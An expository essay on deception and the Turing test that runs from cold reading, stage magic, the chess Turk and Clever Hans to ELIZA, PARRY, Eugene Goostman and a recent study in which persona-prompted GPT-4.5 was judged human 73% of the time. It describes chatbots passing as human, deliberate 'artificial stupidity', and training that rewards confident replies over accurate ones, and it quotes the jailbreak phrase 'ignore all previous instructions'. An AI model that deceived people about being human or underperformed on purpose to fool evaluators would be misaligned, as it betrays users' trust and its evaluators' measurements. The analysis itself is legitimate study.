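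Much of what we know about marks comes from conmen, who have an interest in thinking badly of them. Goffman notes that conmen avoid remorse by telling themselves that the mark is a fool who wanted to make money illegally. That can't be true of all victims, since people who give to a fake charity aren't hoping to cheat anyone. These victims all want the story to be true. A judge in a Turing test has much less reason to want the machine to be human, so the confidence trick is a better model for someone who has become attached to a chatbot over several months than for a judge in a five-minute game.

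### Stage magic

A magician's audience is more like the judge, because both know that someone may be trying to deceive them. Magicians succeed anyway through misdirection, which means controlling what people notice and how they interpret it.

In a trick studied by the psychologist Gustav Kuhn and the neurobiologist Michael Land in 2006, a magician throws a ball into the air twice, then only pretends to throw it, keeping it hidden in his hand. When he looked up on the fake throw as if following the ball, about two-thirds of viewers said they saw it leave his hand and vanish in the air. When he looked at his hand instead, only about a third did. Viewers apparently used his gaze to work out where the ball was, because people usually look at what they are dealing with. The magician uses this ordinary mind-reading to make people see something that never happened.

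Magicians also supply false causes. A magician taps a box with a wand just before showing that the coin inside is gone, so the tap seems to be the cause. He removed the coin a minute earlier, when nobody had any reason to watch his hands. Magicians avoid making claims that people might question. In an example of James Randi's, a magician who wants people to think a box is empty drops it on the stage so that they hear how empty it sounds, rather than telling them it's empty.

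An audience can know that there is a trick without knowing where to look for it. Similarly, a judge who knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine is on guard, but may look for the wrong signs, such as poor spelling or a lack of jokes.

### Kempelen's chess-playing Turk

In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen, an official at the Habsburg court, showed the Empress Maria Theresa a machine that seemed to play chess. A life-sized wooden figure in a turban and Turkish robes sat behind a large cabinet with a chessboard on top. Before each game, Kempelen opened the cabinet's doors one after another and held a candle behind them to show the audience clockwork in one part and mostly empty space in another. He then closed the doors and wound the machine with a key. The figure moved its own pieces and usually won.

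A strong chess player was hiding in the cabinet. He sat on a sliding seat and moved to one side while Kempelen opened the doors on the other, so the audience never saw him. Magnets in the chess pieces moved small metal markers on the underside of the board, and he followed his opponent's moves by watching these by candlelight. He worked the figure's arm with levers. The noise of the clockwork covered any sounds he made, and candles near the figure helped disguise the smoke from his own.

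The audience saw each part of the cabinet empty at some point and concluded that all of it was empty at the same time. The clockwork and the key gave them a false explanation for the moves. The Turk toured Europe and America for decades under Kempelen and a later owner, Johann Maelzel, and Napoleon played against it.

Many people suspected that a person was hidden inside the Turk. One was the writer Edgar Allan Poe, who saw it in America and published an essay about it in 1836, but one of his main arguments was poor. He thought a real chess machine would win every game, and the Turk sometimes lost. Chess computers later lost to people for decades, so his test would have wrongly identified them as people. Poe was right about the Turk despite having a false idea of machines, and judges in a Turing test can be right for equally bad reasons.

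The Turk reversed the imitation game, since a person passed as a machine. Anyone who saw it win and concluded that something nearby could play chess well was correct, and the trick misled people only about who or what was playing. A good performance can therefore be reasonable evidence that an ability exists, even when it misleads people about where the ability comes from. In cold reading, by contrast, the reader doesn't have the ability that impresses the client.

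### Project Alpha

In 1979 the aircraft manufacturer James McDonnell gave Washington University in St. Louis $500,000 for a laboratory to study psychic powers. Its director, the physicist Peter Phillips, was especially interested in people who seemed able to bend metal with their minds. Two teenage magicians, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, posed as psychics and applied separately to be tested. They were secretly working with Randi, a famous magician who exposed people claiming such powers. *Project Alpha*, in The Skeptic's Dictionary, reports that the laboratory picked only these two out of 300 applicants, although Krippner (2016), reviewing *The Project Alpha Papers*, thinks there were only a few dozen.

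Randi also wrote to Phillips with advice on preventing fraud. He warned Phillips not to let subjects change the procedure or have more than one object in front of them at a time, and offered to come and watch at his own expense. Phillips replied that he could run proper experiments without Randi's help.

Shaw and Edwards spent more than 120 hours in experiments there. A *Washington Post* story, which accompanies the CIA's *Recent Adverse Publicity on Parapsychological Research* (1983), explains several of their tricks. In one experiment, the researchers stapled a picture inside an envelope and left Edwards alone with it to concentrate. He pulled out the staples, looked at the picture and put the staples back. Once he dropped a staple in the dark and couldn't find it. He asked to feel the envelope once more, announced what the picture was and tore the envelope open himself, so nobody noticed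 the missing staple and the researchers recorded a success.

In another trick, the magicians bent a metal rod before putting it into a groove in a block of clear plastic. They held it at an angle from which it looked straight, then slowly turned it while appearing to concentrate, so that it seemed to bend as people watched. Sometimes they faked a change in a spoon's shape without bending it. The spoons and other objects on the table had paper tags on loops of string. After the researchers measured the spoons, the magicians swapped the tags, so the next measurements seemed to show that the spoons had changed shape.

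Phillips told the *Post* that he had at one point been "80 percent sure" that the powers were real. According to Krippner, Phillips came close to the truth once, after Shaw and Edwards climbed in through a window at night and arranged some strange effects for the staff to find in the morning. Phillips told a colleague that "a couple of young rascals" had fooled him, but he set the idea aside and didn't mention it to his staff, because he couldn't see why the two would want to play tricks.

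In August 1981 he showed a video of the pair at a convention of parapsychologists, who were sceptical. He then took Randi's advice and tightened the controls, and the pair's apparent powers disappeared. The laboratory stopped testing the two in 1982, and Randi revealed the hoax in January 1983.

In *The Project Alpha Papers*, Phillips (2015) complains that popular accounts leave out these later experiments, which involved no fraud. The laboratory never announced that the powers were genuine, and its first paper described them only as apparent. But the laboratory had a lot of help from Randi, a magician, in correcting itself. Phillips acknowledges that he added words such as "apparently" after discussing the results with Randi and hearing a rumour that the pair were tricksters.

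Phillips's training in physics gave him little protection, because the objects physicists study don't try to fool them. He could measure the bend in a spoon accurately, but the magicians got round this by changing the label. A reply in The New York Review of Books about another supposed metal-bender criticizes the same overconfidence in scientists who admit they can't explain how a conjuror makes an elephant vanish, then insist the next day that no trick could have moved a pill bottle three inches.

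Project Alpha involved one main laboratory, whose staff hoped to find psychic powers, so we can't infer from it how easily scientists in general are fooled. Some of those involved did much better. Krippner mentions a physicist who "saw what was going on right away", and Krippner and another parapsychologist, William Braud, concluded during a visit in 1982 that the pair were hoaxers. Braud had watched one of them through a one-way window, apparently practising with an invisible thread. When they told the staff, one person said it was just playacting. Another said that people with real powers sometimes cheat as well, which is reasoning that lets someone keep believing in a psychic's powers however often the psychic is caught cheating.

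### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed able to add, work with fractions and read. He gave his answers by tapping a hoof. His owner, a retired teacher called Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him. Von Osten sincerely believed in Hans's abilities and didn't charge people to watch. In 1904 a commission that included a zoo director and a circus manager examined Hans and found no sign of a trick.

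The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew. Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer, but right less than one time in ten when the questioner didn't. In one test, von Osten whispered a number to Hans, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add them. Neither man knew the total, and Hans couldn't give it.

Hans also failed when he couldn't see the questioner, so Pfungst looked for a visual signal. He found that questioners leaned forward slightly after asking a question, which started Hans tapping. When the taps reached the right number, the questioners relaxed and raised their heads a little, and Hans stopped. They had no idea they were doing this. Pfungst later took the horse's part himself and could work out the numbers people were thinking of by watching for the same small movement.

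Nobody had deliberately taught Hans to watch his questioners. Von Osten rewarded him with food for right answers, and watching the questioner was evidently easier for a horse than learning arithmetic. The circus manager knew about trained animals and deliberate signals, but nobody was giving Hans any. Looking for a cheat would have solved the problem in St. Louis, but it led the Berlin commission to the wrong conclusion because everyone there was honest.

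### Chatbots and the psychic's con

In 2023 Baldur Bjarnason, who writes about software and has written a book on the business risks of generative AI, argued that chatbots reproduce the psychic's con. He offered two explanations for why so many people think language models are intelligent. Either the technology industry has accidentally created a new kind of mind, or the intelligence is an illusion in the user's mind. He chose the second and compared the illusion to a psychic's show, step by step.

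| A psychic's show | A chatbot |
|---|---|
| Believers are more likely to buy tickets | Enthusiasts are more likely to become regular users |
| The audience has heard that spirits can be vague, which excuses mistakes | Users have heard that it is "early days" and that models "hallucinate", which excuses mistakes |
| The psychic tries out statements until somebody reacts | Many users leave after an answer or two, but some start a conversation |
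| The client finds that a general statement fits | The user finds that a plausible reply fits |
| Each reaction helps the psychic make the next guess | Each message gives the model more text to respond to |
| The client leaves amazed and tells other people | The user leaves amazed and tells other people |

Bjarnason also suggested that this could have come about through training. Companies turn a language model into a chatbot partly by asking people to rank its replies and then training it to produce the kinds they prefer. He argued that many of these people are badly paid and lack the time or knowledge to check facts, so they reward replies that sound right. The training would then favour the confident, agreeable generalities that psychics use.

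A user's impression that a machine understands them is weak evidence that it does. Hyman's clients were equally impressed when he told them the opposite of what their palms supposedly showed, and Garfinkel's participants found good advice in random answers. If people would feel understood whether or not the machine understood them, we can learn very little about the machine from that feeling. The Turing test has the same problem because its only measurement is the judge's impression.

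But Bjarnason goes further and says that a chatbot's answers only seem specific and are really "statistically generic". This confuses being statistical with being generic. Forer's statements were generic because they fitted almost anybody, whereas a language model calculates which words are likely to follow the particular text it has received, and those words may fit nothing else.

You can tell a generic reply from a specific one by swapping replies between people. Forer's students could have exchanged personality sketches without noticing, since the sketches were all the same. If two programmers ask a chatbot about faults in different programs and somebody swaps the answers, both will notice immediately. However, people would often not notice if the swapped reply were something like "That sounds frustrating, what happened next?" Bjarnason's comparison therefore works much better for small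 talk and sympathy than for technical help, and a short Turing test may contain a lot of small talk.

Pfungst's method is a harder test because it uses questions that nobody present can answer. A cold reader would fail it, as Hans did, because cold readers get their answers from the client, just as Hans got his from the questioner. A psychic can't solve a new mathematical problem by watching the client's face. Current language models can solve new problems that their users can't, and computers can check many of the solutions, for example by running a program, so the result doesn't depend on the user's goodwill. Bjarnason's argument therefore gives us a good reason to distrust the impression of intelligence, but it doesn't show that the models have none.

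Bjarnason's choice between a new kind of mind and an illusion also leaves out possibilities. A model could be very good at programming and have no feelings at all, and a user who credited it with both would be right only about the programming. Bjarnason says that language models have no mechanism that would explain intelligence, since they only produce plausible continuations of text. But this description of what models do doesn't limit how well they can do it. A model may have to get the mathematics right to continue a half-finished proof plausibly enough to satisfy a mathematician.

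The point about training is more convincing, because people who can't check an answer may well reward a confident tone. But it applies only to part of the training, because companies also train models on mathematics and programming problems that software marks, and a confident tone doesn't raise the score on those.

Bjarnason also says that anyone can fall for the illusion, and that intelligence can make it stronger because clever people are better at explaining away problems. Hyman similarly suggests that a client needs some intelligence to make sense of a reading. Forer found no significant relationship between his students' ratings and their grades on a quiz, though a class of 39 is too small to rule out a modest one.

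A Turing test judge also has more reason to look for faults than a psychic's audience does. An experimenter tells the judge that one of the witnesses is a machine and asks for the human. A psychic's audience comes hoping to hear from the dead, and some people keep that hope whatever they learn. Skeptic's *How to Convince People You Are Psychic* describes a televised demonstration in which a performer, Rowland, seemed to pass on messages from the dead. One participant, after learning that it was fake, said it didn't matter as long as they had received a sign that felt real.

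Bjarnason says that many psychics deceive people deliberately, while many others also fool themselves, and he thinks the technology industry created its illusion by accident. That makes a chatbot more like Clever Hans than a deliberate fraud. Von Osten rewarded the horse for right answers, and it learned to watch people's heads. Similarly, a company that rewards a model for replies people like may get one that is good at being liked. Neither result requires anyone to intend deception, although some programmers have built chatbots specifically to fool judges.

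## Chatbots built to pass as human

Decades before language models existed, people believed that some very simple programs were human, or at least that the programs understood them. The programs could do so little that people must have imagined most of the intelligence they saw in them.

### ELIZA

ELIZA was the therapist program that Hyman called a primitive cold reader. Joseph Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) explained how it worked, partly to make readers less impressed by it. The program follows a script, a list of keywords with rules attached. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, who mostly rephrases patients' remarks as questions.

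Weizenbaum compares the method to that of a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". Wanting to seem sympathetic, the foreigner replies, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" This works whatever the rest of the sentence means.

In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a user types, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." Weizenbaum printed the script with his paper, so we can trace how the program handles this sentence.

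| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the words before the comma, since they include no keyword | my boyfriend made me come here |
| Swap "my" for "your" and "me" for "you" | your boyfriend made you come here |
| Pick the highest-ranking keyword | "my" |
| Try the pattern "your", then a word for a relative | No match, because "boyfriend" isn't on the list of relatives |
| Try the pattern "your", then anything | Match: "boyfriend made you come here" |
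| Put the matched words into the first stock reply for that pattern | YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE |

When "my" is the top keyword, ELIZA also makes a second sentence from the same words and stores it. Much later, the user says that her father is afraid of everybody, and then types only "Bullies." That contains no keyword, so ELIZA prints the stored sentence, a question about whether this has anything to do with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". The question reads like a therapist's insight, but ELIZA would have printed it after any input without a keyword.

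ELIZA's apparent curiosity about the user's family also comes from its script, which lists four stock replies for "my" followed by a relative. ELIZA gives them in the order listed, asking to hear more about her family, asking who else takes care of her, repeating "your father", and asking what else comes to mind when she thinks of him.

Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, points out that every reply in the conversation except the last responds only to the line just before it, so the reader supplies the continuity. The conversation was probably also a flattering sample. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares several versions of it and concludes that Weizenbaum tidied it up and probably combined more than one conversation.

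ELIZA depended on its role as a therapist. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) quotes Weizenbaum's later explanation. If a psychiatrist says, "Tell me about the fishing fleet in San Francisco," nobody wonders why such a clever man doesn't know about it. The patient assumes that he has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users would therefore mistake its lack of knowledge about the world for a therapist's technique.

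Weizenbaum also told users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and to stay in the patient's role throughout. The replies quickly got worse when users stepped out of that role.

Even so, he reported in 1966 that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA wasn't human, though he didn't say how many. He also wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time, asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few sentences to it. In a 1976 book, he concluded that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

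Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, so her request for privacy doesn't show that she was deluded about it. Someone writing a diary might ask for privacy too. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that users' sense of intimacy persisted after Weizenbaum told them that the program understood nothing. This is good evidence that people can become emotionally involved with a program they know to be simple, but weaker evidence that they are deluded about it.

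The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read understanding into a simple program's output. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that this tendency is normal. ELIZA's users were filling in the meaning of incomplete remarks, as Hyman's clients did and as everyone does in conversation. Shrager thinks Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study this process of interpretation and never meant it to be a chatbot.

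Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they hear, and that keeping a conversation going isn't enough. ELIZA couldn't draw such conclusions because it discarded almost everything the user typed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that none of ELIZA's early users were judges in a Turing test. Nobody gave them a person to compare ELIZA with or asked them to look for a machine.

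### PARRY

Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had advised Weizenbaum, wanted a computer model of paranoia. His program, PARRY, played a paranoid patient in an interview and was more complex than ELIZA. Shrager quotes Colby describing an early version that matched the interviewer's words to one of a set of stored meanings and used that meaning to simulate paranoid thinking.

Colby tested PARRY on professionals. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) reports how paranoid judges thought the speaker seemed in interviews with real patients and with the program. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) tested whether experts could tell the patients from the program. According to History of Information, 33 psychiatrists who read transcripts were right 48% of the time, about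 as often as if they had guessed at random.

These psychiatrists couldn't ask their own questions. In a later test, ten psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by terminal for half an hour or more, and five of them identified the program correctly. That result is also consistent with guessing, but ten judges are too few to rule out real skill. If psychiatrists could identify PARRY 70% of the time, a group of ten would still get five or fewer right about 15% of the time.

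PARRY's role made odd replies even easier to excuse than ELIZA's did. Paranoid patients may be evasive or hostile, or return to an obsession whatever the interviewer asks. PARRY and ELIZA exchanged messages over a computer network at a conference in 1972. One of PARRY's messages was that ELIZA had a one-track mind. ELIZA's reply was a question about why, and PARRY's next response was about going to the track. This would be a strange answer from most people, but a psychiatrist might well take it for a symptom.

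Colby had good reason to choose this role, since he was modelling paranoia. If psychiatrists can't tell the model from a patient, it has at least reproduced how such patients talk in an interview. But this is a much narrower achievement than talking like people in general, because the judges were comparing PARRY with people who find ordinary conversation difficult.

### The Loebner Prize

In 1991 the American businessman Hugh Loebner founded an annual contest for chatbots, which ran until 2019. The first contest restricted each witness to a single topic. The winner, PC Therapist, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so almost any non sequitur could pass as whimsy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the program fooled half the judges.

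Cynthia Clay, a Shakespeare expert, was one of the human witnesses in 1991. Three judges took her for a machine, and at least one of them thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. That judge had the same sort of false idea about machines as Poe had about the Turk. No program at the time could discuss Shakespeare as well as Clay could, so her knowledge should have been evidence that she was human.

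Clay's case may not have been unusual. Pantsar (2025) notes in *Intelligence is not deception* that judges in such tests tend to mistake people for machines more often than machines for people, probably because they know that a machine is taking part. People who expect a trick are evidently less inclined to assume that they are talking to something with a mind.

The programs had less protection in later contests and did badly. According to the Stanford entry, fairly obvious questioning exposed the programs of the 1990s, and leading researchers found the contest embarrassing. Everyone understood that the entrants were competing only with each other for the small annual prize.

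### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014, news organisations around the world reported that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test for the first time. It had fooled 10 of 30 judges (33%) in five-minute conversations at an event in London. Its persona was a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine with a pet guinea pig.

The organisers used the 30% error rate from Turing's forecast as the pass mark. If two of the ten judges it fooled had answered differently, the program would have fallen short. With only 30 judges, a result of 33% is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 51%, so we can infer little from it about how often Goostman would fool people in general. PC Therapist had already fooled a larger share of its judges in 1991, and according to the Stanford entry, Cleverbot did better than either program in 2011.

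Goostman's persona mattered because it supplied an innocent explanation for mistakes. A child may not know much, someone writing in a second language may misunderstand a question, and a boy in Ukraine may not know about British television.

An example with invented figures shows how much a program can gain by posing as a child writing in a foreign language. Suppose half of a weak program's replies don't fit the question, while an adult native speaker gives such a reply only once in 50. Each such reply then multiplies the odds that a supposed adult is a machine by 25. If a real 13-year-old writing in a foreign language would give such a reply once in five, each one multiplies the odds for a supposed child by only 2.5. After three such replies, the odds that the witness is a machine have risen more than 15,000-fold if it claims to be the adult, but only about 16-fold if it claims to be the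 child.

The persona may also have made some judges suspicious because they wondered why the organisers would recruit a Ukrainian child. But a program that can't avoid mistakes has much more to gain from an excuse for them than it has to lose from that suspicion.

Despite the judges' errors, people who knew how Goostman worked didn't take its score as a measure of intelligence. Pantsar observes that AI researchers mostly ignored the result, and that they have never generally accepted a program as intelligent because it passed a Turing test.

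### What the programs had in common

ELIZA, PARRY and Goostman each played a character from whom we expect less than a full conversation, and each role excused the program's greatest weakness. ELIZA, for example, had no knowledge, so it played a psychotherapist, who could keep a conversation going without showing any.

A program can also hide its ignorance by controlling the topic. ELIZA answered questions with questions, so the user did nearly all the talking. PARRY could return to its obsessions, and PC Therapist's topic had no wrong answers.

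Programmers can also add deliberate mistakes, such as typing errors or the wrong sums that Turing suggested. Researchers call this "artificial stupidity". Making a machine less capable can therefore raise its score. Clay's experience suggests that an expert might score better by pretending to know less.

Short sessions help a chatbot pass as human because every reply is another chance to be caught. If each reply has a 10% chance of exposing the program, it will go undetected through five replies 59% of the time, but through 20 replies only 12% of the time and through 50 about once in 200 attempts. In a 1962 article quoted by Shrager, Weizenbaum wrote that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool people. He suggested measuring success by multiplying the percentage of people fooled by the time they take to catch on. A five-minute test takes almost no account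 of that time.

### Training for the test

In *The flawed Turing test*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) cites Goodhart's law as a general reason to distrust a pass by such programs. Under this law, a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it.

In his example, a school inspector questions some 14-year-olds about the French Revolution and prime numbers, and listens to them play pieces from a Mozart opera. They do so well that the inspector is ready to approve the school. Then the inspector learns that the principal predicted these questions and that the pupils have spent three years studying nothing else. Their answers are as good as before, but they are now very poor evidence of an all-round education.

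Armstrong then imagines a program designed to track rats across a city. If it unexpectedly passed the Turing test, he would think it very likely to be genuinely intelligent, because it is hard to see how else it could have acquired the ability. If a program built for the test passed, an obvious alternative explanation would be that its makers had found a way to pass that doesn't require much intelligence. Armstrong treats this as a matter of degree, and says that longer and more complicated tests would be better evidence. He recommends keeping the tests varied and secret, and testing skills the machine wasn't trained in, for instance by asking a chatbot to do calculus.

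A reader replied under Armstrong's essay that Turing had already solved the problem by letting the judge ask anything, which leaves programmers no list of questions to prepare for. There is also no fixed pass mark to dispute, because a person answers the same questions at the same time.

The reader suggested asking which is heavier, the judge's big toe or a Boeing 747, and then which is heavier, a symphony or a sonnet. A programmer might have prepared answers to both, but the judge can then ask which question is better for exposing a machine, and that answer depends on the pair. With 10,000 possible questions, there are 100 million ordered pairs, so storing an answer for each one soon becomes hopeless.

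The reply is right about stored answers. In the Loebner contests, simple questioning exposed programs that relied on them. But the reply also depends on judges using their freedom to choose questions. Most people have never had to prove that a stranger is human, and in five minutes many of them will ask where the witness lives and what music they like. The same reader admits that childhood and family are close to a fixed curriculum, so programmers can prepare a good cover story for them.

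Programmers can also prepare for the judge. Like cold readers, they don't know in advance what the other person will say, but they know that people tend to make sense of vague replies, forgive a child's mistakes and expect machines to be humourless. Letting the judge ask anything therefore makes the test much harder to pass with stored answers, but gives much less protection against a program that exploits how people interpret answers.

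Armstrong wrongly expected the first machines to pass the test to be specialists that could do little except chat. Language models can also write software and solve mathematical problems. His argument still applies in part, because language models learn by imitating human writing, which is close to what the test rewards. Experimenters also often give them a persona prompt, an instruction about what sort of person to play. A pass by a language model is therefore better evidence of general intelligence than Goostman's, but weaker evidence than a pass by the rat-tracker would be.

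### Deception as a criterion

Pantsar objects that the test rewards the wrong skill even when nobody trains for it. To pass, a machine has to present itself as something it isn't, and he sees no reason to tie intelligence to that. Some birds, for example, lead predators away from their nests by pretending to be injured, which biologists usually attribute to instinct. Developers also usually have reasons to make machines recognisable as machines, so they may never give a capable system the skill the test requires.

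Impersonating a person through hours of open questioning would take wide knowledge and a good grasp of how people think, whereas a bird feigning a broken wing needs only a single trick. This is a fair defence of a long Turing test with skilled judges, but a weak one of the five-minute version, in which the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled some judges with a handful of tricks.

Pantsar proposes a "community-based intelligence test" instead. Researchers add an AI system to an online community, such as a group of mathematicians, without telling the members. The system does what the other members do, in this case writing and discussing proofs, perhaps for a couple of years. The researchers then find out whether anyone has recognised it as a machine. For instance, if several new members joined together, the researchers could reveal that one was a computer and ask which. Nobody trains the system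 to pose as human, so if a member asked whether it was a computer, it would say yes and fail the test.

This test would remove the incentive for artificial stupidity, and a system couldn't rely on a few stock phrases for two years among mathematicians. But the researchers would still have to invent a name for the system, and perhaps a university post, and deceive a whole community that hadn't agreed to take part. Pantsar acknowledges these ethical problems, and nobody has yet run the test. The test also assesses ability in only one field, so a pass wouldn't show general intelligence.

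The proposal also relies on attribution bias more than Turing's does. A Turing test judge at least knows that there is a machine to find. Members of an online group normally assume that other members are people, so they might fail to notice a machine because they aren't looking for one. Pantsar expects communities to exclude incompetent members, and mathematicians probably would, because they check each other's proofs. But then the proofs are the evidence of intelligence, and mathematicians could check them just as well if they knew a machine had written them. Hiding the author's identity would still help with mathematicians who refuse to credit a machine with anything.

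## What judges did when language models took the test

Judges in the Loebner contests could usually expose a program with a simple question, because its programmers had prepared a limited number of replies. Language models can answer sensibly on almost any subject, which gives them a real chance of winning Turing's three-party game. Jones and Bergen ran 1,023 such games of up to five minutes and another 396 that lasted 15 minutes. In the short games, judges comparing a person with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character.

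### The San Diego games

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The students had an average age of 21, and the Prolific group 39. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chat windows side by side, wrote the first message in each and then took turns with the witnesses. After five minutes, or sooner if they had made up their mind, the judge picked the human, rated their confidence and typed a reason. Nobody learned between rounds whether they had been right. The median conversation had eight messages.

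The machine witnesses were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older GPT-4o and a modern copy of ELIZA. The software delayed each reply based on the length of the messages, so that the machines didn't answer suspiciously fast.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa under two sets of instructions each. The basic set told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. It also supplied things a human player would know, such as the rules, recent news, and either the payment or that term's psychology courses. The fuller set added a persona prompt describing a young introvert who uses slang and knows internet culture. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) reprints part of this prompt, which tells the model that it is "a bit nerdy and introverted" and doesn't try very hard to prove it is human. Jones and Bergen chose the prompt because it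 did best of five in an exploratory study, so the results show what the models could do with good instructions rather than typical ones.

The table gives each machine's win rate, for which 50% is chance.

| Machine witness | Short games, everyone | Students | Prolific | 15-minute games, Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
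| LLaMa with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% | – |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was chosen as the human over the real person significantly more often than chance in both groups. LLaMa achieved this only among the Prolific participants, and its 45% among students was not significantly different from chance. Without the persona, both models usually lost to the students' classmates, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better in either group than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. The persona raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points, whereas GPT-4.5 without it scored only 13 points higher than ELIZA.

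Jones and Bergen still count the results with the persona as passes. They argue that every program needs instructions, and that a language model without any would say it was an AI. That seems fair, since ELIZA's script is a set of instructions too. But the basic prompt did tell the models the goal, and they mostly couldn't work out how to reach it on their own.

### ELIZA as a check on guessing

A machine passes when judges do no better than chance at telling it from a human. But bored judges who click at random would give any machine a win rate of about 50%, however bad it was. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out. It won only 23% of its games, so the judges were paying at least some attention.

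Judges may still have guessed quite often. If they guessed in 46% of ELIZA's games and got all the others right, ELIZA would win 23% of its games. But guessing moves any machine's win rate towards 50%, so it can't explain GPT-4.5's rate of 73%. If judges also guessed in 46% of GPT-4.5's games, they must have picked GPT-4.5 as the human in about 93% of the rest.

ELIZA is so crude that a judge who spots it might still miss a subtler program. GPT-4.5 without the persona is a harder check. Students correctly picked the human in 72% of games against that version, but in only 31% of games against GPT-4.5 with the persona. They could evidently recognise the model fairly well until the persona changed its manner.

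If judges couldn't distinguish GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have chosen it as the human about half the time, not 73% of the time. They must have noticed some difference and taken it for a sign of humanity. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare the witnesses with their own ideas of how people and machines talk, and that GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than many real people did. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if they had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old, as GPT-4.5 was.

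### What judges asked

In 61% of the short games, the judge made small talk, asking what the witness had done that day or what they did for a living. In half the games, the judge asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Judges asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested awareness of things like the weather or the game's interface in 13%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. (These figures add up to more than 100% because a judge could do several of these things in one game.)

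Turing's own sample questions involved a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. The main reason to think that passing would require wide abilities was that the judge could ask about anything, but these judges rarely used that freedom. They made small talk instead, where vague, agreeable replies like a cold reader's work best.

Some questions that judges expected to be hard for a machine were easy. Asking about the weather or about human experiences, such as being in love, was among the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen point out that models have learned from a lot of writing about these subjects. Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions ("ignore all previous instructions"). But few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges, so it isn't clear that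 the tricks helped.

Students asked more questions about logic and mathematics, while the Prolific participants asked more about emotions and more often dared the witness to say something taboo. The students were more accurate with all but one kind of question, so the difference in questions doesn't explain their higher accuracy. Jones and Bergen think the students may have benefited from knowledge they shared with the human witness, such as current slang and the places to eat on campus.

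### Why judges decided as they did

The most common reasons judges gave for their choices were about style, which they mentioned in 27% of games with remarks such as "they had a typo". Another 23% of reasons were about how the conversation went, such as its smoothness or a witness who kept dodging questions. Many judges could only say that their choice felt right. Judges cited knowledge and reasoning much less often. A persona prompt that changes a model's style therefore changes the feature judges pay most attention to.

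Judges were less likely to use the most reliable clues, which were how directly a witness dealt with questions and what the witness didn't know. One explained that the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know." In 1991, a judge took the Shakespeare expert Cynthia Clay for a machine because she knew too much. That was poor reasoning when no program could match her, but it is good reasoning now that language models can recall more facts than almost anyone. To pass, a machine now has to hide how much it can recall, much as Turing expected it to hide its skill at arithmetic.

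Judges took ELIZA for a human in 31 of its 133 short games. When Jones and Bergen read the judges' explanations, they found that many had chosen ELIZA because it didn't behave like an AI. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". These judges expected a chatbot to be polite and helpful, so when ELIZA ignored their questions and turned their words back on them, they concluded that it must be an uncooperative person. Some judges may also have been gullible or inattentive, which would fit the ELIZA effect.

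The judges had a false idea of machines, like Edgar Allan Poe, who believed that a real chess machine would never lose. This is a different mistake from reading sympathy into a stock phrase, because ELIZA's understanding didn't impress the judges, and some seem to have found the program unpleasant. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier online test with one witness at a time, ELIZA did better than all four chatbots based on GPT-3.5, a much more capable program. GPT-3.5 probably sounded more like what people expected from an AI.

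### Whether experience with chatbots helps

Jones and Bergen asked judges how often they used chatbots and how much they knew about language models. Neither was significantly related to accuracy in the student group, the Prolific group or the 15-minute games. Age and education made no consistent difference either. The students who thought they had done well generally had, but this wasn't true of the Prolific participants.

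The lack of a relationship may be partly because each person judged only four short games, or two long ones. With four verdicts, luck can easily leave a good judge with two correct and a poor judge with three, so a modest advantage would be hard to detect. Judges also rated their own knowledge.

Ordinary experience with chatbots may also mislead judges. Someone who uses a chatbot for work learns to recognise its default manner, which is tidy, courteous and eager to help. A persona prompt removes that manner, which may make a regular user more confident that the witness is a person. If so, knowing how developers train a model wouldn't help much, because a judge could know that without knowing how the model sounds when prompted to play a bored teenager.

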